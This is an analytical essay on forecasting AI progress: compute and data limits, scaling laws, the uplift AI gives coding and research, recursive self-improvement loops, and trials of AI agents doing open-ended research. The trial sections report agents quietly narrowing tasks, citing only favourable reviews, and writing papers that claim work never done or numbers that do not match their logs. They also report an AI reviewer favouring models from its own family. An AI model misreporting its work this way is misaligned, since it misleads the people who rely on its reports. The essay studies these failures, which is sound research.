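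AI agents depend on both processing speed and how quickly data can move through memory and between chips. An Epoch AI index that includes both showed capacity for running agents growing 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute alone. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would allow a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, a range too wide to rule out much.

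The supply of text is growing much more slowly than demand for it. The same study put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and expected it to grow by only 50% by 2030, though images, video and audio might triple the usable data. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that a very large model trained in 2026 could make good use of 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. Developers can repeat text up to about five times with little loss, which would make the archive equivalent to 1,200 trillion tokens. But the amount of text a model can use grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would need more than 1,200 trillion tokens within about a year and a half, even if every page in the archive were worth training on.

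The number of research staff also grows slowly. A company can hire experienced researchers from its rivals, but that does not increase the total number in the field. Only automating the researchers' work would remove this limit.

Some past predictions that compute growth must slow were premature. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an older report that the field would have to turn away from "more compute" as its dominant strategy. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI expected a slowdown "soon", but more than a year later its dashboard still showed fivefold growth in training compute, although it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Epoch AI also rejects the idea of a sudden halt, because even if spending stopped rising, companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could still train new models.

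### What ten times the compute buys

The inputs have to multiply because the returns diminish. Researchers describe the relation with a scaling law, a formula that links a model's error to the compute used to train it. Here the error is the model's average error in predicting text, leaving out the part that no model could remove. In the version from 2020, now mainly of historical interest,

reducible error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

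Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), which cuts it by about 11%. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that halving the error takes 20 doublings of compute. That is a factor of about a million, which would take nearly nine years at the current fivefold growth a year. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that companies have already halved the error once this way. Another halving would take another millionfold increase, and he thinks a third is probably out of reach.

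An 11% fall in error can still bring a large gain in ability, because error is averaged over every word, and most words are easy to predict. Suppose 15% of a model's error comes from the rare steps where a mistake ruins a task. If the whole improvement came from those steps, it would remove almost three quarters of those mistakes. In a simple model Ord has used, an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Cutting that chance to about a quarter of its original value would make the agent's time horizon nearly four times as long.

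Whitfill and colleagues measured how time horizon varies with compute in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in almost the same way. Models with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. This relation held fairly well across a 10,000-fold range of compute, with some flattening among the largest models. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, so the figure is rough, but it shows why little can be concluded about ability from a small exponent for error alone.

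### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Companies have turned to reinforcement learning and have also let models write out longer reasoning before they answer. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both are expensive ways to keep improving models.

He begins with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise with compute. Using 100 times more compute for thinking raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. OpenAI's training curves for o1 and its successor o3 fit this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

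Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning because the feedback is sparse. A model trained to predict text gets a correction at every word, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same compute.

These poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training. If it adds 1% to the cost, a company can do ten times as much and add only 10%. But a chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for all the training before it. From that point, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase by about nine. In November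 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two before the cheap gains ran out.

Models can also improve by thinking for longer, but this costs money every time they are used. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides what a model costs to run on a task by the hours a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and about $120 an hour, roughly the cost of a software engineer, on tasks that take two hours. In Ord's small sample, models that could complete longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. He calls the evidence moderate and suspects that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models were too high.

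A result from September 2026 shows how much an AI company can spend on a single answer. OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for the run. The estimate includes a guess that it cost OpenAI about one million dollars.

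In February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expects the boost that AI progress gets from growing compute to fall by about half, though he allows that a new method could restore it. He also said METR's time horizons might keep rising, because METR measures what a model can do with little regard to cost. Testing his prediction would therefore require more than METR's chart alone, since it would mean comparing what successive models can do for the same money.

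### Cheaper models and better methods

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first but argues that they quickly become cheaper. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips.

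Epoch AI also treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs whose compute axes originally had no numbers. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. In one later, much smaller experiment, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope.

The reply is convincing for abilities that already exist, but it is a weaker answer to Ord's point about the newest ones, because anyone who wants the longest time horizon available has to pay for it before the price falls. Epoch AI adds that costs may fall more slowly in future, since very small models may never handle general agent work. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of models trained to imitate larger ones. Still, high prices delay wide use more than they delay automated research, because an AI company might gladly pay $120 an hour for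 research it could not otherwise get done.

Prices can mislead unless they are measured per finished task. Epoch AI has estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. It now considers its earlier price data poor evidence here, partly because they do not account for reasoning models, which may use many more tokens on a task. The price per token can also rise while the cost of a task falls. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because each token had become nearly three times as expensive.

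Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware. At those rates, a company with a fixed budget would still get the equivalent of ten times more compute every 1.6 years.

Estimates of the gain from algorithms range from about 3 to 60 times a year, largely because they measure different things. Estimates based on how well models predict text leave out most of what happens later in training. Estimates based on how little compute a new model needs to match last year's best are much higher, because the new model can learn from the old one's output. That shortcut does not help anyone build the first model at a new level. Whitfill and colleagues worked backwards from METR's time horizons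 and got 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. If the high estimates applied to the most advanced models, a slowdown in compute would be fairly harmless, but the data do not show that they apply.

### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see predictive value in compute trends but want independent tests of the forecasts built on them. Whitfill and colleagues offer one such forecast and state its assumptions. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Improving efficiency takes experiments, which also need compute, so slower growth in compute slows efficiency gains too. Since compute and time horizons each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, they conclude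 that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to happen during the slower period. If the flattening they saw among the largest open models is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

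The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute alone limits the search for better algorithms. Under that assumption, extra AI researchers would add nothing, which rules out the feedback loop that the rapid forecasts rely on. When Whitfill and colleagues included human staff, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but they assumed staff numbers would keep growing at their past rate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance a compute shortage would not hold back AI systems that improve their own software.

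Progress since 2024 also doesn't fit strict proportionality well. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to three or four, while Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute stayed near fivefold a year. METR has also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to a summary by Globaia. Something else must have contributed. If it was mainly reinforcement learning and longer thinking in their first years, when they were cheap, as Ord's account suggests, the extra speed should fade as those methods become expensive. The extra speed could last if AI systems were already doing a useful share of the research.

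The physical limits mostly arrive too late to affect whether the earliest forecasts come true. The AI Futures Project expects an automated researcher in 2027, but OpenAI's projected slowdown starts around 2028, and the leading companies can probably keep taking chips from everyone else for a few years. Ord's slowdown could come early enough to affect these forecasts, but it is based on less data. If 2027 passes without an automated researcher, past trends would be weaker evidence for one in the early 2030s, because the inputs behind those trends would by then be growing more slowly.

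## Models of how faster coding affects research

If growth in compute slows, AI systems could keep progress going by doing more of the research themselves. So far they have contributed most clearly to programming, so a forecaster needs some way to convert faster coding into faster research. The simplest is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much one faster part speeds up the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

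overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher has ten hours of work, five of which are coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes half an hour, and the whole job takes five and a half hours, making it 1.8 times faster overall. Making the coding a hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup to 1.98, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2, because the other five hours of work remain.

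Steve Newman used Amdahl's law to argue against the 2,500-fold speed-up at the end of AI 2027. A speed-up that large is possible only if no more than one part in 2,500 of the original work still goes at a human pace. In a work-year of 2,000 hours, that is 48 minutes, so even a five-minute conversation once a month would exceed the limit.

The forecasters can answer that by then AI does all the research, including the judging, so no step is limited to human speed. That answer doesn't apply to the earlier stage, when AI has automated only the coding. They expected an automated coder to make algorithmic progress five times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that would require coding to be at least 80% of the work, unless the same system also helped with much of the rest.

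### When code can replace other work

Researchers can change their mix of coding and other work, whereas the mix is fixed in Amdahl's law. When coding is fast, someone can build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon deciding which one is best. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is zero for left and right shoes, because more of one is useless without more of the other, and high for butter and margarine, because either can easily replace the other.

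A standard formula with this number in it is

overall speed-up = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes s^p, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. The table shows the results when coding is half the work.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research speed-up if coding is 10 times faster | Limit if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
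| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | none |
| 2 | 5.5 | none |

The same tenfold gain in coding could therefore speed up research by 80% or by 450%. Nobody has directly measured σ for AI research, but in July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work around this. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked which combinations of coding speed-up and substitutability could produce that figure.

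He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped only with coding, and that researchers divided their time in whatever way produced the most research. "Researcher uplift" here means how many times faster every researcher would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to get the same benefit without AI.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
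|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Take the row where σ is 0.5. Extra code is not worth much without more thinking, so researchers cut their coding from half their time to about a sixth. They could still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. They would then have far more time for everything else, and that is where much of the uplift would come from. In the bottom row, AI has sped up coding only fourfold, but code is such a good replacement for other work that researchers do almost nothing else. The two effects nearly cancel, so the uplift stays close to 2.8 across the table. (This is partly luck. The estimate depends least on σ when code output has risen about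 7.4-fold, and the actual figure happened to be 8.)

The top row would rule out the strict form of Amdahl's law. If other work were a fixed bottleneck, researchers would never want more than twice as much code as before, however fast coding became. Kwa thinks AI has made coding less than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it. These estimates imply that σ is at least 0.5.

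All of this depends on researchers writing code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone confident that judgement is a bottleneck could instead conclude that much of the new code is not worth having. Kwa lists examples from METR, where people have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI systems may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI.

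Kwa estimates that the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code much less than routine code, and to about 2 if AI code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. He considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

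Other METR researchers disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With σ at 1, the uplift would be only 1.6. Rush also questions who counts as a contributor, since the figure covers people who write code at Anthropic, not just researchers. His doubts seem well founded, because a count of merged lines doesn't show what the lines were for.

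### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also needs compute for experiments, and AI does not increase that just by speeding up the staff. Ryan Greenblatt offers a conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026):

speed of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly affect. With compute unchanged, the figure of 2.83 from the middle of Kwa's table would make research 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Rush's numbers would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that AI progress is only 20% to 50% faster, or less if AI has mainly sped up staff who do no research.

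In a survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift from Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at about four times. Greenblatt responded that he thought the true figure was nearer 1.55, and that a real fourfold uplift would radically shorten his timelines. People can mean very different things by a fourfold uplift. Someone who now does four times as many tasks may have added mostly tasks that were not worth doing before. A company whose whole staff could work four times as fast would gain much more, even more than it would from having four times as many employees.

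Estimates also differ on how much uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40 if it meant the survey figure. Two people could therefore agree on the uplift and still disagree about whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

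### When the loop can sustain itself

A one-off speed-up is not an explosion. The rapid forecasts need faster research to produce better AI, which makes research faster again, with each round at least as large as the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. They find that the strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

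loop strength = (return to research) × (research gained from ability) × (ability gained from better algorithms)

Progress keeps speeding up if the feedback factor is above 1, but each round of gains is smaller than the last if it is below 1. As good ideas become harder to find, the return to research falls, which lowers the factor.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have each grown about threefold a year. To estimate how algorithmic efficiency affects a model's ability, they use Epoch AI's data on how ability rises with compute and treat better algorithms as equivalent to more compute. On that basis, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double research effort, or increase it by about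 15% for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would therefore sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. No one has published that measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the longer period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, when the score rose 16 points. If uplift went from nothing to the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey over that period, research productivity rose by about 9% per point.

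At 9%, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. If a company permanently increased its research effort by 10%, its algorithms would eventually be 10% more efficient. The better models would then add another 5.6%, and the next round about 3%, until the total levelled off near 23%. A loop below the threshold can therefore more than double the effect of an increase in research effort without causing runaway growth.

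The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also be more than tripling. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

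The fourfold uplift pushes the result in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be too high, and it measures staff speed rather than research output. If Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is right and converts to research at Redwood Research's rate, the gain is about 3% per point, and the loop would have to be five times stronger to sustain itself. With Greenblatt's figure of 1.55, it would have to be ten times stronger.

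Naam also estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, but his argument is different. He expects diminishing returns at every step, with each more capable model adding a smaller speed-up than the last and each further gain in capability requiring more compute and money. He thinks full automation would not remove those requirements. He also relies on OpenAI's records, in which AI reliably completes only short research tasks without help.

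A company with an automated researcher could run millions of copies of it, and in many models of an intelligence explosion, much of the speed comes from those copies. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) argues that running more agents at once mostly gets more problems solved sooner, and helps much less with problems that were too hard for one agent. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gain fades quickly and may stop altogether, though he would like more data. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, because each unit of AI progress has taken more research spending than the last. Their model, summarised in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

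Researchers disagree about the loop's present strength mainly because they disagree about how much AI now adds to research. With a fourfold uplift, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, and with an uplift of one and a half, it has a tenth. All these estimates are averages over a period in which the effect was growing. Anthropic's code output per person more than tripled in the last two quarters of Kwa's data, so the latest ECI points may have added much more research than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them described their calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

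The formula also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and this second loop could help sustain the first. But some better algorithms help only at larger scale, so if a company stopped adding compute, those algorithms would soon stop producing gains, however quickly AI systems discovered them.

Passing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute that process needs almost to nothing, training becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving, as Amdahl's law predicts. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from the common observation that AI has so far taken only the low-hanging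 fruit, and compare an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples.

Toby Ord adds a limit on speed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each generation takes time because a new model has to be trained before it can do any research. If each generation always took six months, it could still improve on the last by a larger factor than before, and growth would be faster than exponential. But with only two generations a year, ability could never become infinite on a definite date. That would require the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero. The curves in AI 2027's timeline model that reached infinity in under four years did not include this limit.

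### Three replies to the bottleneck argument

The first reply is that researchers will shift their time to whatever is slow. Someone who no longer spends half the day programming can spend that time choosing experiments and reading results. In Kwa's table, when σ is 0.5, the share of time available for work other than coding rises from 50% to 83%. Two thirds more human time then goes into the bottleneck, although the bottleneck remains. This shift can happen only once, because researchers who have stopped coding have no more coding hours to move.

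The second is that AI will speed up judgement as well. If AI made all the other work only 1.3 times faster, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. There is some early evidence that AI can help with choices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one or noticing that neither is worth a month's work.

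The third reply is that good judgement matters less when researchers can run enough experiments. If a skilled researcher picks ideas that work one time in five and an AI system picks ideas that work one time in twenty, the AI system can find as many working ideas by testing four times as many. Much of research already consists of testing ideas that fail. The Decoder reports on METR's study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster. Each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours, and the contestants METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

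The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the pattern of mathematics, where AI systems have made rapid gains through persistence. He thinks both fields contain many easy discoveries that nobody has had the patience to look for.

This is the best of the three replies for small experiments with quick, clear results. It is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only in a large training run, because running four times as many of those tests takes four times as much compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute, but their findings were inconclusive. Patel's comparison has a similar weakness, because a computer can check a proof at once, while it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile.

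### What AI researchers expect to be slow

Researchers who build AI systems disagree about what would limit the automation of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven raised compute as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder to automate.

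Two of them thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. A doctoral student said this might be difficult to learn because most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to pick out the valuable few.

Others saw no such barrier. Seventeen described a path in which AI systems first help with programming, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. A scientist at a leading AI company said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. A professor viewed automated research as a huge search through the settings that affect a model's performance, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

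Most researchers at the AI companies expected no major obstacles, while academics more often did. The company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, and a scientist who had left one of the companies said that people there had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive, because their colleagues may think them cranks for talking about an intelligence explosion.

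Interviews like these are better evidence of what to measure than of what the results will be. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited declined or did not reply, and some of the 25 participants came through personal contacts. The interviews also took place before most of the rise in code output that Kwa analysed. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) mentions other interview-based research, which estimated that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. That range is so wide that almost any of the models above could fit it.

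### From delegated tasks to faster progress

In September 2026, Arvind Narayanan described a chain from delegated tasks to automated processes to faster progress. Each link needs its own evidence, and the eightfold rise in code is relevant mainly to the first.

To show that researchers can delegate a task, a company needs records of AI finishing real work to an acceptable standard without anyone stepping in. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because, as Chan and colleagues note, they mostly cover software engineering and leave out how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks is closer to such records.

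Automating the research process takes more than delegating many tasks, because someone has to decide what to do next, notice when a result is wrong and know when to give up. Trials that give agents a whole research question test this directly. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions. If AI has taken over only the coding, researchers should spend more of their time on planning and review. If it has taken over the whole research process, they should spend fewer hours on those as well, and the company should need fewer people for the same research. Publishing how staff divide their time would also help determine σ, which Kwa had to leave open.

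The last link requires evidence both that capabilities are improving faster than before and that AI is the reason. METR has estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) replied that the company's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its capabilities.

The cleanest way to separate the two causes would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expected almost nothing from extra researchers alone but a lot from both together, compute would be the bottleneck,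 and automating the researchers would speed up research much less than forecasters of rapid timelines assume.

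## Trials of AI agents on open-ended research

Research judgement is easier to test in parts than as a whole. A researcher has to form a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it, recognise a dead end and know when a result is good enough. Suppose a researcher suspects that a small language model would learn faster if its training texts were ordered from easy to hard. One training run that finishes 2% sooner could be luck, so the researcher has to decide how many runs, on which texts and at what model sizes, would convince a sceptic. If the gain disappears in a larger model, the researcher has to choose whether to repair the method or drop it. If the gain survives, they still have to judge whether 2% is worth reporting.

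Coding tests rarely require these decisions, because the task comes with a goal and usually a score. In 2026, several groups ran trials that left more of these decisions to AI agents. Three of the trials used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but got very different results, so the model alone can't explain the differences.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main research question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

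They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether researchers could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper, from the University of Toronto, concerned a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its goal was a detector that would raise an alarm when new data made the model less accurate.

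Each agent ran on OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). Each had $3,000 to spend on model calls, a separate budget for GPUs, its own computer and access to the web. The agents had five days to finish, which the organisers later extended to six. They could also start subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

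Both sets of authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents struggled to decide what would count as a fair test. They mostly used small, handmade or synthetic datasets and gave up on ideas after weak experiments. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours.

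The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector based on the model's inner workings could succeed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he objected to concluding from a few failures that every such detector must fail, which he called "proof by example".

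Both agents made small repairs and never started again, although both could have handed the question to a subagent with no information about the failed attempts. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and duller as it discarded each one.

The agents also had warning that their papers were not good enough, because their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. They responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool gave a more favourable verdict than the others, and both agents cited it in their final reports. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper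 again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human writing are bad at judging how much they can do in an hour.

On the conference's six-point scale, the Personas paper got a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject"). The graders criticized the choice of data and experiments, saw little that was new, and struggled to find the results in the dense prose. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. A search of the logs found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results, and in five cases the main agent caught a subagent inventing or misreporting something.

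The team then repeated the TabPFN trial with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It improved on the earlier trial by finding a real dataset to test on, but its experiments were again too small to settle anything, and it contributed nothing new. Since one agent failed with money left over and this one failed after running out, a bigger budget would probably not have been enough.

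### How much two cases can show

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Before the trial, the collaborators' median guess was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". At 30%, two failures would happen about half the time, so the grades alone should hardly change that estimate.

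The logs are better evidence because the same weaknesses appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and the rerun. But the logs have to be interpreted, and the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on an early idea. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

The trial also had no human comparison. The original authors took months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, in a note he said he would leave out of a real review. A reviewer who had not written that paper couldn't have made this complaint. The agents had to submit something, so they could not report that the project had failed,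 as a sensible researcher might have done.

Two larger trials in the autumn included newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Each of nine agents was shown the conditions and attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition. Lee and colleagues saw agents check their own work too leniently, backtrack too little and reduce the scope of the task without saying so, much as in the shadow evaluations.

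Honesty was much worse than in the shadow evaluations, with 114 submissions failing an integrity check. Most often, the paper reported work the agent had not done or numbers that did not match its own logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. The check was strict, since a submission failed if it failed any single item. Astra was also the judge.

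That conflict of interest could matter, because *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI reviewer running on Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards other Claude models. The paper's trial used 56 tasks that physicists had built from projects they had worked on for at least two weeks. The agent received a brief like the one a supervisor gives at the start of a project and had to return numerical results and a manuscript. A program checked the numerical results, and an AI reviewer graded the rest against the physicist's criteria.

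No combination of model and settings passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. When You and colleagues went through Astra's attempts by hand, they blamed its failures mainly on loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in knowledge and errors of execution mattered less. This fits the objection about research judgement, but a pass rate of one in four on such projects is also much better than none. (The research behind 18 of the tasks has already appeared in print, which may have made those easier.)

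People chose the research question in all these trials, but *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also left that choice to the agents. Two AI reviewers scored the five resulting papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly have predicted the main answer from the study's design. This evidence is suggestive at best, because AI reviewers are a weak authority on which questions are worth asking.

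### Agents with a clear score

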